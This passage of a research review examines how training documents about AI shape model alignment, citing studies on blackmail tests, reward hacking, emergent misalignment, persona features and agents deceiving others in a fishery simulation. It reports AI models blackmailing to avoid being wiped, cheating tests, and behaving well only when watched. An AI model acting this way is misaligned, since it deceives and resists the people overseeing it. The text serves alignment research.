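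OpenAI also mentions that the documents may have taught the models to recognize tests and behave better in them than elsewhere, since many of the documents are about AIs under evaluation. It did not control for this possibility.

If the salience hypothesis is right, suspicion text such as essays arguing that AI systems will deceive us might make a model slightly better behaved in chat, or at least no worse, because these essays discuss the same failures as the synthetic documents. A story like the one about Ruth, in which someone distrusts an AI but nobody discusses how an AI might go wrong, would have less of this effect.

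### Stories about admirable AIs

Kutasov and colleagues were trying to fix the kind of misbehaviour seen in one of Anthropic's tests. In that test, a model handles email at a fictional company, learns that an employee is about to have the model wiped, and finds evidence of his affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 percent of runs. Other tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

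The researchers gave a pretrained model Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and had the model write stories about an AI that lives up to the constitution. The stories were not about blackmail or any of the other tests. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then on some ordinary chat data, significantly reduced misconduct on the tests. Training on a much larger set that combined stories with documents discussing the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

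They also added about 12,000 stories in which an AI showed good "mental health", for example by staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting a boundary. This reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In experiments with a smaller model, the advantage from training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

Tice and colleagues also rewrote public-domain novels to include good AI characters, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a happy and steadfast AI companion. Adding about 880 million tokens of these stories to midtraining worked far less well than adding their usual good-conduct documents. They suggest this may be because most of the text was plot and scenery, or because their small models couldn't apply a lesson from a river journey to a high-stakes decision.

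The stories by Kutasov and colleagues also differ in that they often narrate how the AI makes its decisions. Other results from the same project suggest that this matters. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting temptation in scenarios very like the tests lowered its misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 percent, but the rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also explained its values. Stories in which people distrust an AI usually describe the people's thoughts rather than the AI's, so they may teach a model little about how an AI decides what to do.

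#### Whether science fiction caused the problem

Anthropic's explanation of where the blackmail came from is an inference, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the measured drop from 65 to 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail. When they ran a smaller version of their post-training, the rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that the behaviour was already there and post-training had failed to remove it. They also point out that the model behaved worse under names other than Claude. Both findings are good reasons to look for the source in pretraining, but pretraining data contains much besides stories about robots, including accounts of people who blackmail each other to keep their jobs.

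The technical post says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Anthropic's public statement was firmer, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation," according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

The success of the new stories does not prove that hostile fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories might reduce blackmail whatever caused it. A developer could test this explanation directly by pretraining a model without the hostile fiction and checking whether it still blackmailed anyone. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues comes closest, but the filter removed far more than fiction, and the model was too small for tests of this kind. Together, the two projects make it plausible that pretraining text about AI contributed to the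 problem, but they do not show that fiction was the part responsible.

### Description without demonstration

Distrustful text often doesn't show how an AI behaves, so if it influences a model, it must do so mostly through description. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how much description can influence models of up to 110 billion parameters. In an invented job, the model assigned crews to trading voyages and could either follow the rules of a charter or choose the cheapest crew. One version of the model received 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which one to follow.

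When the two motives later conflicted, this model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The documents had determined how it interpreted the ambiguous examples. But when the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13 percent. The model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

The researchers also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent in one large model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. Many of the documents showed a model obeying the rules. When the researchers replaced the ones that showed a model obeying these two rules with documents that only described obedience, the benefit shrank in both models.

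The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of later training. The documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from ambiguous examples by imitation, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement without reasoning first.

A column expressing distrust of AI gives a model even less guidance on how to act than these documents did, because it rarely describes what an AI would do in a given situation. Assistant training also supplies many thousands of contrary examples. These results suggest that such columns should have little effect on a finished assistant wherever those examples apply. Cases that later training leaves ambiguous are more worrying, because there the documents did determine what the model chose. The comparison is imperfect because Baines and colleagues deliberately chose an invented world about which the models had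 no earlier associations. Models already have many associations with AI, and a small influence in the same direction might add to them.

### Suspicion and personas in these experiments

Hu, Tice, Kutasov and their colleagues did not vary suspicion of the AI while holding its conduct fixed, and neither did OpenAI. The paired documents from Tice and colleagues kept the situation the same and changed the AI's conduct.

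Still, their good-conduct documents put a rough limit on the harm that distrust can do. Many of them show AIs that people test, audit or doubt, and adding them reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points. If the distrust in those scenes did any damage, the good conduct and accompanying reasoning far outweighed it. The result is weaker evidence about an essay that contains distrust but no good conduct.

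Kutasov and colleagues came closer to deliberately mixing hostile opinion with good conduct. They told the model that wrote their training documents to vary the tone, and that some documents would probably criticize the constitution. One suggested source was a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. But any quotation from Claude had to follow the constitution fully, because the model being trained "could learn that this is how they behave". Anthropic therefore allowed criticism but guarded against examples of bad conduct. Training on the documents improved the model, but the researchers did not compare them with a uniformly admiring set. Criticizing a constitution, or doubting that AI will progress quickly, is also different from distrusting an AI's motives.

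None of the four projects reports measuring a persona direction. Tice and colleagues propose that others use their released models for such work, since the models differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. Until someone does, the models' behaviour is the only evidence of whether a malicious persona was involved.

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned each of their four main assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the rest. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, even the good-conduct model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. If misconduct documents strengthened a malicious persona and good-conduct documents weakened it, the misconduct model should have been easier to corrupt than the good-conduct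 model. This is only weak evidence against a persona effect, because the harmful fine-tuning may have been strong enough to hide a modest difference.

OpenAI's chat tests support the same conclusion. They included questions from Betley, Wang and their colleagues that detect emergent misalignment, and the model trained on misconduct documents did at least as well on these as the model trained on none. If the misconduct documents had given the model a malicious persona strong enough to affect ordinary answers, it should have done worse.

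Models scored much worse on the two-option questions after the harmful fine-tuning, so the questions can detect broad misalignment. But they are less helpful because a model that has only learned to expect misconduct from AIs would also do badly. Good behaviour can be just as ambiguous. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature became more active after training on a few bad answers, while the model still passed the main test for misalignment.

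## Whether documents can move persona features without changing behaviour

Training a model on web pages about villains can make a villainous persona more active inside it without making its answers villainous. Clemens Vetter, David Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn report this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Their study is the closest anyone has come to measuring how ordinary documents affect persona features.

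### Finding the features in four open models

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or computer security. As controls, they fine-tuned other copies of each model on good advice about the same subjects. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 17 to 35 percent of test questions, and the controls almost never did.

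For each model, the researchers took the 200 features that had risen most in each subject. They read the labels and picked out about 30 that suggested manipulation, sarcasm, role-play or jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Features for refusing requests, empathetic language and identifying as an assistant had weakened.

They then steered the well-behaved copies toward each candidate feature, allowing at most 10 percent incoherent answers, as in the GPT-4o study. One candidate in five produced misaligned answers. The strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 that is active on requests for the assistant to become "uncensored" or "evil", produced them 62 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent after the most effective harmful fine-tuning. Features picked at random from the same lists almost never had this effect in the three models where they were tested.

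As in GPT-4o, how much a feature rose poorly predicted its effect on behaviour. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise was among the five that rose most in all three subjects, but steering toward it made only 10 percent of answers misaligned. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona had the strongest steering effect of all, but ranked between 87th and 120th by how much it rose. A rise in a persona feature is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone has also tested the model's behaviour.

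### Which web pages activate them

Vetter and colleagues sampled one million web pages from the public Olmo 3 training data, spread evenly over 24 topics, to see what kind of pretraining text the features might have come from. They ran the pages through the models, averaged each feature's strength over all the tokens on a page, and ranked the pages by that average. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so the ranking shows what activates a feature now but not where the model learned it.

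Some features were most active on pages about dark fictional characters, often from fan sites. Others were most active on pages about domination, including reports that framed vigilante violence as self-defence and first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm features responded to a tone of mockery and cynical criticism. They were active on pages about so many subjects that sometimes no topic made up more than a tenth of the top results. Many of the top pages were blogs and opinion posts about politics or morals.

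The feature is active on the accounts of abuse because of what they describe, even though the people who wrote them are victims, not villains. An article expressing concern about a manipulative AI might activate the same feature for the same reason.

### What training on the pages did

For each of 23 features, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 pages that activated it most. They used each page, unedited, as the assistant's reply to the request "Tell me about this". The targeted feature rose in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight it rose enough to rank among the model's 200 most amplified features. They do not report how much random pages would have raised the same features, so part of the rise may come from training an assistant on web text of any kind.

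The models trained on raw pages often answered questions with text that looked like a web page. The researchers therefore turned pages for three of the features into question-and-answer pairs. They started from each feature's top 50,000 pages, had a language model score them for quality and misaligned content, and had Llama write a question that each page might answer. They kept the 1,000 best pairs, and GPT-4o-mini made two versions of each. In one, it removed menus and other web clutter but otherwise left the human text unchanged. In the other, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and a new answer in the same tone.

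The table shows the results for the two Gemma models at the highest learning rate, with the bad medical advice from the first experiment for comparison. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Training text | Gemma 2, misaligned | Gemma 2, incoherent | Gemma 3, misaligned | Gemma 3, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text from the feature's top pages | 2.3 | 73.3 | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| Human text from random pages | 3.8 | 66.3 | 1.7 | 37.1 |
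| Machine-written pairs based on the top pages | 6.3 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Machine-written pairs based on random pages | 3.8 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Bad medical advice | 27.5 | 7.1 | 35.0 | 5.4 |

The human text did not reliably produce coherent misalignment in any model or setting. The machine-written pairs did, but less than a third as often as a dataset of bad medical advice with about five times as many examples.

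Training on pairs based on the top pages also produced more misaligned answers than training on pairs based on random pages, 5.2 percent versus 2.3 percent across both models and two learning rates. The difference went the same way in all four comparisons, but only one was statistically significant on its own, and each setting had only one training run. The random pages also don't seem to have gone through the scoring for misaligned content, so that filter may explain as much of the gap as the persona feature does.

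### Why the human text had so little effect

Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already has the persona, and that the machine-written pairs, whose replies are in the persona's voice, teach it to use that voice when it speaks as the assistant. This would explain why so few pairs are needed and why pairs made for one model worked on another. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.8 percent of the time, the highest rate in the experiment, after training on pairs made from the pages for Gemma 3's jailbreak persona. The researchers offer this explanation as one interpretation and did not test it.

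Another possible explanation is that the format mattered most. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues compared the misalignment directions that different datasets produced in a Qwen model. The direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the one from answers expressing odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but only 0.46 with the one from the same medical advice rewritten as code. The two datasets with a similar conversational format therefore produced more similar directions than the two with the same content. But the human text in the Bonn experiment also appeared as replies to questions, so format can explain the result only if it includes whether a reply reads like something an assistant would write.

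Machine phrasing might also have its own effect. A chat model predicts another chat model's prose well and an old blog post poorly, so learning the blog post probably requires larger changes to the weights, which could damage the model's ability to answer at all. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human writing produced emergent misalignment, which is consistent with the weak results Wang and colleagues got from flawed human answers.

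The rewriting may have changed the content as well. GPT-4o-mini had to turn each page into an assistant's answer without softening it or adding warnings. If it turned a description of a manipulative husband into advice that takes his side, the new pair shows misconduct by the assistant, which the original page did not. In that case, the experiment mainly compared descriptions of misconduct with demonstrations of it, and only incidentally compared human with machine writing.

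Finally, the human-text results are hard to interpret because the model was so often incoherent. Only coherent answers can count as misaligned, and after training on human text, Gemma 2 answered coherently only about 27 percent of the time. Of those coherent answers, 8.6 percent were misaligned, compared with 7.5 percent after training on the machine-written pairs. By that measure, the human text did no better at keeping the model aligned. But the figure for random human pages was 11 percent, so the misaligned answers probably came from general damage to the model and had little to do with villains.

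Lowering the learning rate tenfold avoided the damage but had little effect of any kind. At that rate, Gemma 3 trained on 500 human texts stayed coherent and gave misaligned answers 0.8 percent of the time. Training on 1,000 machine-written pairs raised that to only 2.1 percent.

A cleaner method would train the base model, rather than the finished assistant, on the web pages and then add the resulting weight change to the assistant. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes earlier work that took this approach because narrow fine-tuning damages assistants. The paper applies a similar idea to knowledge from documents. Nobody has yet used this method on the pages that activate persona features.

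The experiment therefore shows that a persona feature can rise without a matching change in behaviour, but the pages might have harmed a model that could still write coherently.

### Where suspicion text would fall

Vetter and colleagues did not test distrust of AI as a category. Their ranking retrieved villains, domination and mockery, and most text expressing suspicion of AI contains none of these. A security guide that tells engineers not to trust their own model would probably rank low for every feature on the list. A sarcastic column about chatbots might rank high for a sarcasm feature, but so would one about airline food. If training on hostile columns about AI raised such a feature, their tone alone could explain it.

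Gemma 3 has a feature about AI, whereas none of the ten that Wang and colleagues listed for GPT-4o was. The feature's label describes artificial intelligence and futuristic scenarios, especially space colonization and dystopia, and the feature makes words like "apocalypse" and "totalitarian" more likely. After the model was trained on bad medical advice, this feature was the 21st most amplified, ranking well above the jailbreak persona.

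Steering a well-behaved copy toward this feature had little effect, producing at most 4.4 percent misaligned answers. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned copies cut misaligned answers from 35 to 4 percent in the medical copy, from 25 to 9 percent in the legal one and from 27 to 7 percent in the security one. Subtracting the jailbreak persona instead cut them to 5, 16 and 6 percent, respectively.

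This is the best sign so far that ideas about AI catastrophe play some part in emergent misalignment. But subtracting the feature may only have made apocalyptic vocabulary harder to produce. The test includes questions that invite grand answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a model that can't easily produce that vocabulary will give fewer apocalyptic answers whatever persona it has. The researchers tested whether random features could produce misalignment, but not whether subtracting them could remove it, so nobody knows how much subtracting an unrelated feature would have helped. The feature also concerns dystopias, where the AI usually does something terrible, so Ruth's doubts about her bookkeeping AI would hardly activate it.

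A fan page about a tyrant has the tyrant's voice but doesn't connect it with an AI assistant. An essay arguing that AI assistants deceive their users explicitly connects deceit with AI assistants but contains little of a deceiver's voice. If the binding explanation is right, this difference could make suspicion text either safer or more dangerous than the villain pages. The Bonn results show that a voice without the connection is not enough to change behaviour, but they don't show whether the connection would be enough for a model that already learned many deceitful voices in pretraining.

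### A planted belief that passed the tests

Conversely, a model can learn to say the right things without changing underneath. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to use documents to protect a model from emergent misalignment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, told it about two ways to cheat, and rewarded it for passing. The model learned to cheat nearly every time and became misaligned in other settings too. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented the wider misalignment but not the cheating.

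Jose and Stastny then put the same message into documents describing a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. One was a magazine article dated 2035 about how AI safety had come to embrace exploits. They trained the model on about 56,000 of these documents, some 200 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related tasks, and held to it more often than the original model did under hostile questioning and in debate. It also rated its own cheating more highly.

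They then repeated the same reinforcement learning without the protective prompt, and the documents increased misalignment. On a misalignment score from 0 to 1, averaged over ten measures, the cheating models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those that weren't.

Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning. After training on the documents, the model was already far more likely to use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could detect misalignment. Excluding that test gives a fairer picture of the later training's effect. With it excluded, learning to cheat raised the score by 0.13 in the model trained on the documents and by 0.03 in the model without them.

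Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment, even though the documents described reward hacking favourably. To check whether documents could influence later training at all, they wrote about 19,000 more with the claim that AIs that reward hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not associate the two. After training on these documents and then learning to reward hack, the model gave many more consequence-based answers to ethical questions, but neither step had much effect alone. They conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. They used one model and one set of tasks, and they acknowledge that more or better documents might have worked.

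O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with a new token that had no prior meaning. They used it to name a "quarantine" mode, and trained a base model of 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in that mode and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt placing it in quarantine, and tested it without that prompt. Its rate of broad misalignment was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents.

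The protection did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the quarantine prompt brought some of the misbehaviour back. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well. Still, training on hundreds of millions of tokens about misbehaving AIs left this model better protected against later bad training, because the documents also specified when such behaviour applied.

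Of the two kinds of text, suspicion text can have an effect more easily. Models have already been trained on a great deal of text about deceitful AI, so it would reinforce an existing association rather than override one. Jose and Stastny's result also suggests that a document's attitude may matter less than which ideas it mentions together. If a cheerful article about reward hacking can strengthen the link between reward hacking and misalignment, an article defending AI against charges of deception might strengthen the link between AI and deception. However, neither project measured a persona feature, so the strengthened association may not involve a persona.

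### How documents change what later training teaches

The most worrying effect of suspicion text might not appear until a developer trains the model on something else. In an example of how this can happen, from *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One set explained it by the belief that good things should be affordable, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. In copies trained only on the documents, these preferences were much weaker.

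The same method also reduced more serious misbehaviour. The researchers tested two Qwen models as email agents that learn they may be replaced and have a chance to leak company data or put an employee in danger. The models misbehaved 68 and 54 percent of the time. After training on documents about how to think about self-preservation, followed by simple conversations in which an assistant behaved well, the rates fell to 5 and 7 percent. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone lowered the rates nearly as much. With the documents, one model needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a given level of good behaviour, and the other needed 10 to 60 times fewer.

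The documents gave the model a reason for the behaviour, and the conversations made the behaviour habitual. Text that treats AI as untrustworthy can also supply reasons. Suppose a model has read thousands of essays arguing that AIs behave well only while people are watching, and its developer then trains it on conversations in which an assistant is honest. Those conversations are equally consistent with an assistant that is honest and one that behaves well because it is watched, and the essays make the second explanation more plausible to the model. The model would then pass any test that looked like a test, but might behave differently when it believed no one was watching. No one has tried this. If it happened, a researcher who measured persona features on ordinary questions after the essays, but before the conversations, might find no change.

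Two studies give reason to doubt that the effect would be strong. Li and colleagues chose fine-tuning data that agreed with their documents, and one model did as well without the documents when it was fine-tuned on enough good conversations with written-out reasoning. Baines and colleagues found that a few contrary examples could undo the influence of their trading charter, and they saw something similar with reinforcement learning. Their model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. In a second experiment, they trained models on documents about an invented version of Python and then on examples that used only half of its new rules. The models used the other half less as fine-tuning went on.

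Developers can therefore probably train away the "honest while watched" interpretation if they can show an assistant being honest when unobserved. Such examples are hard to make convincing, because a model may reasonably suspect that its developer has seen everything in its training data.

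## A close parallel: training a model to distrust its users

None of the experiments discussed so far both trained a model on distrustful documents and measured its persona directions. Kumar and colleagues did both, but their documents express distrust of the people who use AI. Models trained on them came to distrust users and became manipulative themselves. Their activations shifted toward characters such as saboteurs and spies, but blocking or reversing such shifts hardly changed the behaviour the researchers tested.

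### One task with four motives

The researchers compiled 1,625 scenarios from OpenAI and Anthropic reports on how people use their products. Each scenario combines a field, a role and a task. For example, a product manager uses an AI assistant to draft a strategy document. For each planned document, Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote an outline that left the person's motive blank. It then wrote the document four times, giving the person a different motive each time.

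In the prosocial version, the product manager wants to make the product usable by people with severe motor impairments. In the self-advancing version, the manager hopes to rise in the company by fair means, and in the task-focused version, the manager just needs to finish the document. In the antisocial version, the manager wants to deceive executives about whether the project is feasible, get a bigger budget and leave the engineers with impossible deadlines. Every training document also states or assumes that the motive it describes is the most common one among users of AI assistants.

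The four versions share their genre, names, dates and approximate length, so differences between the trained models should come from the motives. Each corpus had 12,358 documents, about 11 million words of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar text. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on each corpus, then repeated this with Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. The results below are averages over the Qwen copies, except where Olmo is named.

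Besides expressing distrust, these documents report that users deceive and coerce other people, which makes them the human counterpart of misconduct text. The counterpart of Ruth's doubts about her bookkeeping AI would be a document in which someone suspects users who have done nothing wrong. None of the four corpora was designed to include such documents.

### How the models treated people

The documents changed the models' answers about users. The rate of endorsing claims that users mainly exploit others was 7 percent for the original model and 98 percent for the antisocial model. Its score for trust in people in general fell from 4.0 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, although the documents were about people who use AI.

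Kumar and colleagues then gave the models 300 tasks, each worded in three ways so that the user's intent was harmless, ambiguous or malicious. The antisocial model saw a bad motive in 78 percent of the harmless requests, while no other model did so in more than 2 percent. On ambiguous requests, the antisocial model was just as suspicious of users whose five earlier requests had been kind as of those whose earlier requests had been exploitative.

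The antisocial model was slightly less helpful than the original model on harmless requests but more helpful on malicious ones. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full help, it scored 0.79 on harmless requests, compared with 0.87 for the original model, and 0.27 on malicious requests, compared with 0.03. It also helped more when the user's earlier requests had been exploitative. Caution alone would explain the lower score on harmless requests but not the higher score on malicious ones. The model may have learned that users have bad motives and that assistants help them anyway, which is how the antisocial documents describe them.

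The researchers also used a trust game, in which the model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. The researchers showed each model ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The antisocial model then sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The original model sent $3.93 to the person and $3.64 to the device, so the antisocial model specifically distrusted people.

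Without any record, the results were less consistent. The antisocial model sent a stranger $3.47, which was less than the prosocial model sent but more than the original model's $1.54, even though the antisocial model had much lower trust scores. In Olmo, antisocial training did lower the payment, from the original model's $2.3 to $1.1.

#### The fishery

In a simulated fishery, five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The fish can last indefinitely if each agent takes 10 tons a month. Groups of five original models kept the lake stocked for the full 12 months in all five runs.

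When Kumar and colleagues replaced one of the five agents with an antisocial model, all 15 groups ruined the fishery, after 3.7 months on average. With a prosocial model in its place, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. In every run, the antisocial agent wrote a plan in its first private notes to mislead the others, and it later exceeded its own promised catch 82 percent of the time. In one run, the group agreed on a limit of 10 tons, and the agent decided to catch 12 because it could explain away such a small excess. It then told the others that it hadn't meant to throw things off balance.

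Some of this behaviour follows from an expectation that others will cheat. In one set of notes, the model wrote that the other fishermen were "likely employing similar strategies of deception and coercion", and it took 25 tons. A person with the same expectation might do the same without being malicious in general.

But the change went further than self-defence. On a questionnaire that tests for the "dark triad" traits in everyday situations, the antisocial model chose Machiavellian responses 96 percent of the time, up from 22 percent. Psychopathic responses rose from 2 to 96 percent and narcissistic ones from 12 to 86 percent. On eight of the open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used to detect emergent misalignment, the model's average alignment rating fell from 84 to 23 out of 100. Each copy answered each question only once, so the sample is small, but the three copies scored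 almost the same and Olmo showed the same pattern.

### What the models came to believe about AI

The appendices also report beliefs on subjects the documents did not cover. Kumar and colleagues asked how people generally treat AI assistants and offered four answers, one in the spirit of each corpus. The antisocial model favoured the answer that people manipulate, deceive or coerce assistants to get around their limits. On the purpose of safety training, it favoured the answer that the training imposes the developer's will on an assistant by means the assistant would not accept.

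Olmo changed in the same direction. Before antisocial training, it favoured the answers that people use assistants fairly for their own goals and that safety training protects the public. Afterwards, it gave a probability of 99 percent to the answer that people manipulate assistants and 48 percent to the answer that safety training bends assistants to the developer's will.

Marks and colleagues thought beliefs like these might make the Assistant resentful. Here, a model acquired the belief in mistreatment from documents about something else, and it also became hostile. However, the researchers did not test whether the belief caused any of the hostility.

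The belief itself may also be shallow. The antisocial answers use words like "manipulating" and "deceiving", which resemble the language of the training documents, so the model may have picked those answers because they sounded familiar. The original Qwen model already gave 37 percent of its probability to the antisocial answer about how people treat AI, and a copy trained on stories of bad luck, with nobody to blame, gave it 52 percent.

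### A persona shift that did not explain the behaviour

All four kinds of trained model moved away from the default assistant along the Assistant Axis, and the antisocial model moved farthest. Since even the prosocial model moved, some of this drift probably comes from training an assistant on documents of any kind.

To find out which characters the models had moved toward, Kumar and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from each model under neutral system prompts and averaged the activations. They subtracted the antisocial model's average from the prosocial model's and compared the difference with the directions that Lu and colleagues had published for their roles and for 240 traits. The prosocial end pointed toward the caregiver, optimist and altruist roles, and the antisocial end toward the saboteur, spy and hacker roles and the cynical, competitive and callous traits. The absolute cosine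 similarities were between 0.31 and 0.41, whereas the best match for a random direction rarely exceeded 0.05.

This difference looks like a move toward a malicious persona, but it is a difference between two trained models, so part of it may come from the prosocial model moving toward the caregiver. Each model also wrote its own answers, so the activations may reflect the content of those answers as well as the model's persona.

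The names of the roles may also make the shift sound more sinister than it was. Lu and colleagues mapped the roles in the same Qwen model, and the third-largest difference among the roles ran from caregivers, counselors and empaths to hackers, spies and saboteurs. They tentatively labeled the two ends empathetic and blunt. The antisocial model may therefore have become colder without taking on the character of a saboteur.

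#### Testing whether the shift mattered

Two experiments tested whether the persona shift caused the change in behaviour. The first capped each model's drift along the Assistant Axis. This left the models' beliefs about users unchanged but lowered the average payment in the trust game, from $5.78 to $5.55 for the prosocial model and from $4.01 to $3.29 for the antisocial model. The gap between them grew from about $1.77 to $2.26.

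The second experiment used steering. The researchers combined the role and trait directions into one persona direction and measured how far apart the prosocial and antisocial models were along it. They then pushed the original model that far toward each of the two, and pushed each trained model back toward the original. The two trained models' payments differed by $1.66 in this experiment. If the persona shift caused that difference, pushing the original model across the whole gap should have changed its payment by about as much. Neither this push nor one twice as strong changed any model's payment by more than $0.09, about 5 percent of the difference. The models' beliefs about users also hardly changed.

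The persona shift and the change in payments may instead be separate effects of the same training. The antisocial documents describe users as exploitative, which changes how the model predicts other players will behave. They also contain thousands of descriptions of deceitful people, which could shift its activations toward such characters. If payments depend mainly on the model's predictions about other players, steering the persona will have little effect on payments.

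Expectations and character can separate like this, at least in part, as Sun and Zhang found for altruism. They also showed that payments are an imperfect measure of character. When they steered a model toward forgiveness, it sounded more forgiving to a judge but sent less money to a player who had betrayed it, explaining that small amounts were a careful way to rebuild trust.

Kumar and colleagues tested capping and persona steering only on payments in the trust game and beliefs about users. They did not test whether either would reduce the lying in the fishery, the dark-triad scores or the bad answers to open-ended questions. A malicious persona would be most likely to show up in these untested behaviours, and the experiments do not rule out that such a persona caused them. The experiments do show that a persona shift alone does not explain everything that changed.

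In Nadaf's experiment, deleting persona directions throughout harmful fine-tuning prevented all the misalignment, but deleting them afterwards removed only 36 percent of it. Persona directions can therefore be necessary for a change to form but account for only part of it afterwards. Nobody has tried deleting them while a model trains on the antisocial documents.

Capping may also have targeted the wrong direction. Nadaf's persona directions overlapped considerably with the Assistant Axis (average cosine 0.565). When Nadaf removed the overlap from these directions and deleted only the remainder, the treatment still prevented all the misalignment. In that case, the misalignment depended on a part of the persona that capping along the Assistant Axis would not change.

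### Which part of the documents did the harm

The antisocial documents are unpleasant to read and contain both people with bad motives and assistants that help people do harm. Kumar and colleagues tried to separate these features by training Qwen3-32B on further corpora, using the same method for each.

For the first control, they wrote the antisocial documents again with instructions to leave out descriptions of the assistant's character or behavior, beyond the ordinary steps of using it. A filter rejected documents that broke certain rules. For another control, they used documents from Tice and colleagues that show AIs choosing the misaligned action. The table compares the results. The fishery row counts groups in which one agent was the model being tested and the other four were original models.

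| Measure | Original model | Antisocial documents | Same, without assistant conduct | AI misconduct documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that users mainly exploit others (%) | 7 | 98 | 100 | 8 |
| Trust in AI users (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Machiavellian choices (%) | 22 | 96 | 95 | 29 |
| Psychopathic choices (%) | 2 | 96 | 90 | 5 |
| Alignment rating (0 to 100) | 84 | 23 | 30 | 85 |
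| Fishery groups lasting 12 months | 5 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Removing the descriptions of assistants made little difference to most of these measures, so the harm seems to come mainly from what the documents say about people. The removal did make the model less deceptive in the fishery, where it planned to mislead the others in 13 of 43 private decisions, compared with 38 of 56 with the original antisocial documents. The model also became more generous, giving $9.39 out of $10 to a person who had no way to return any money, compared with $3.02.

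Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal was incomplete. One of the remaining documents describes an AI system as "optimized for a world" where people mostly want to manipulate others. The researchers conclude that the effects persist when descriptions of assistants are much rarer, but they do not rule out that such descriptions play a part.

To test the effect of gloomy text, the researchers trained a model on about 8,400 stories of misfortune in which nobody was to blame. In one, a late frost kills every blossom in an orchard that a bus driver had hoped would support his family. The model did not come to believe that users were exploitative, and it rarely saw bad motives in harmless requests. When asked to describe users in its own words, it used the vocabulary of manipulation 4 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the antisocial model. It sent less money in the trust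 game than the original model did, although it was no more suspicious of the people receiving it.

This control covers sadness better than hostility. The researchers made sure the emotion in the stories was almost never directed at a person, whereas a column expressing distrust of AI usually has a target. They also trained only one Qwen copy on these stories and got no usable fishery results, because the model tended to answer questions about its catch with long sad narratives.

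By contrast, the model trained on documents about AI misconduct trusted people nearly as much as the original did and answered the open-ended questions just as well. Two-thirds of the fishery groups that included it collapsed early, so it was not harmless. But in its 102 private decisions, it never planned to mislead the others, and it described its own catch as cooperative or fair in 101 of them.

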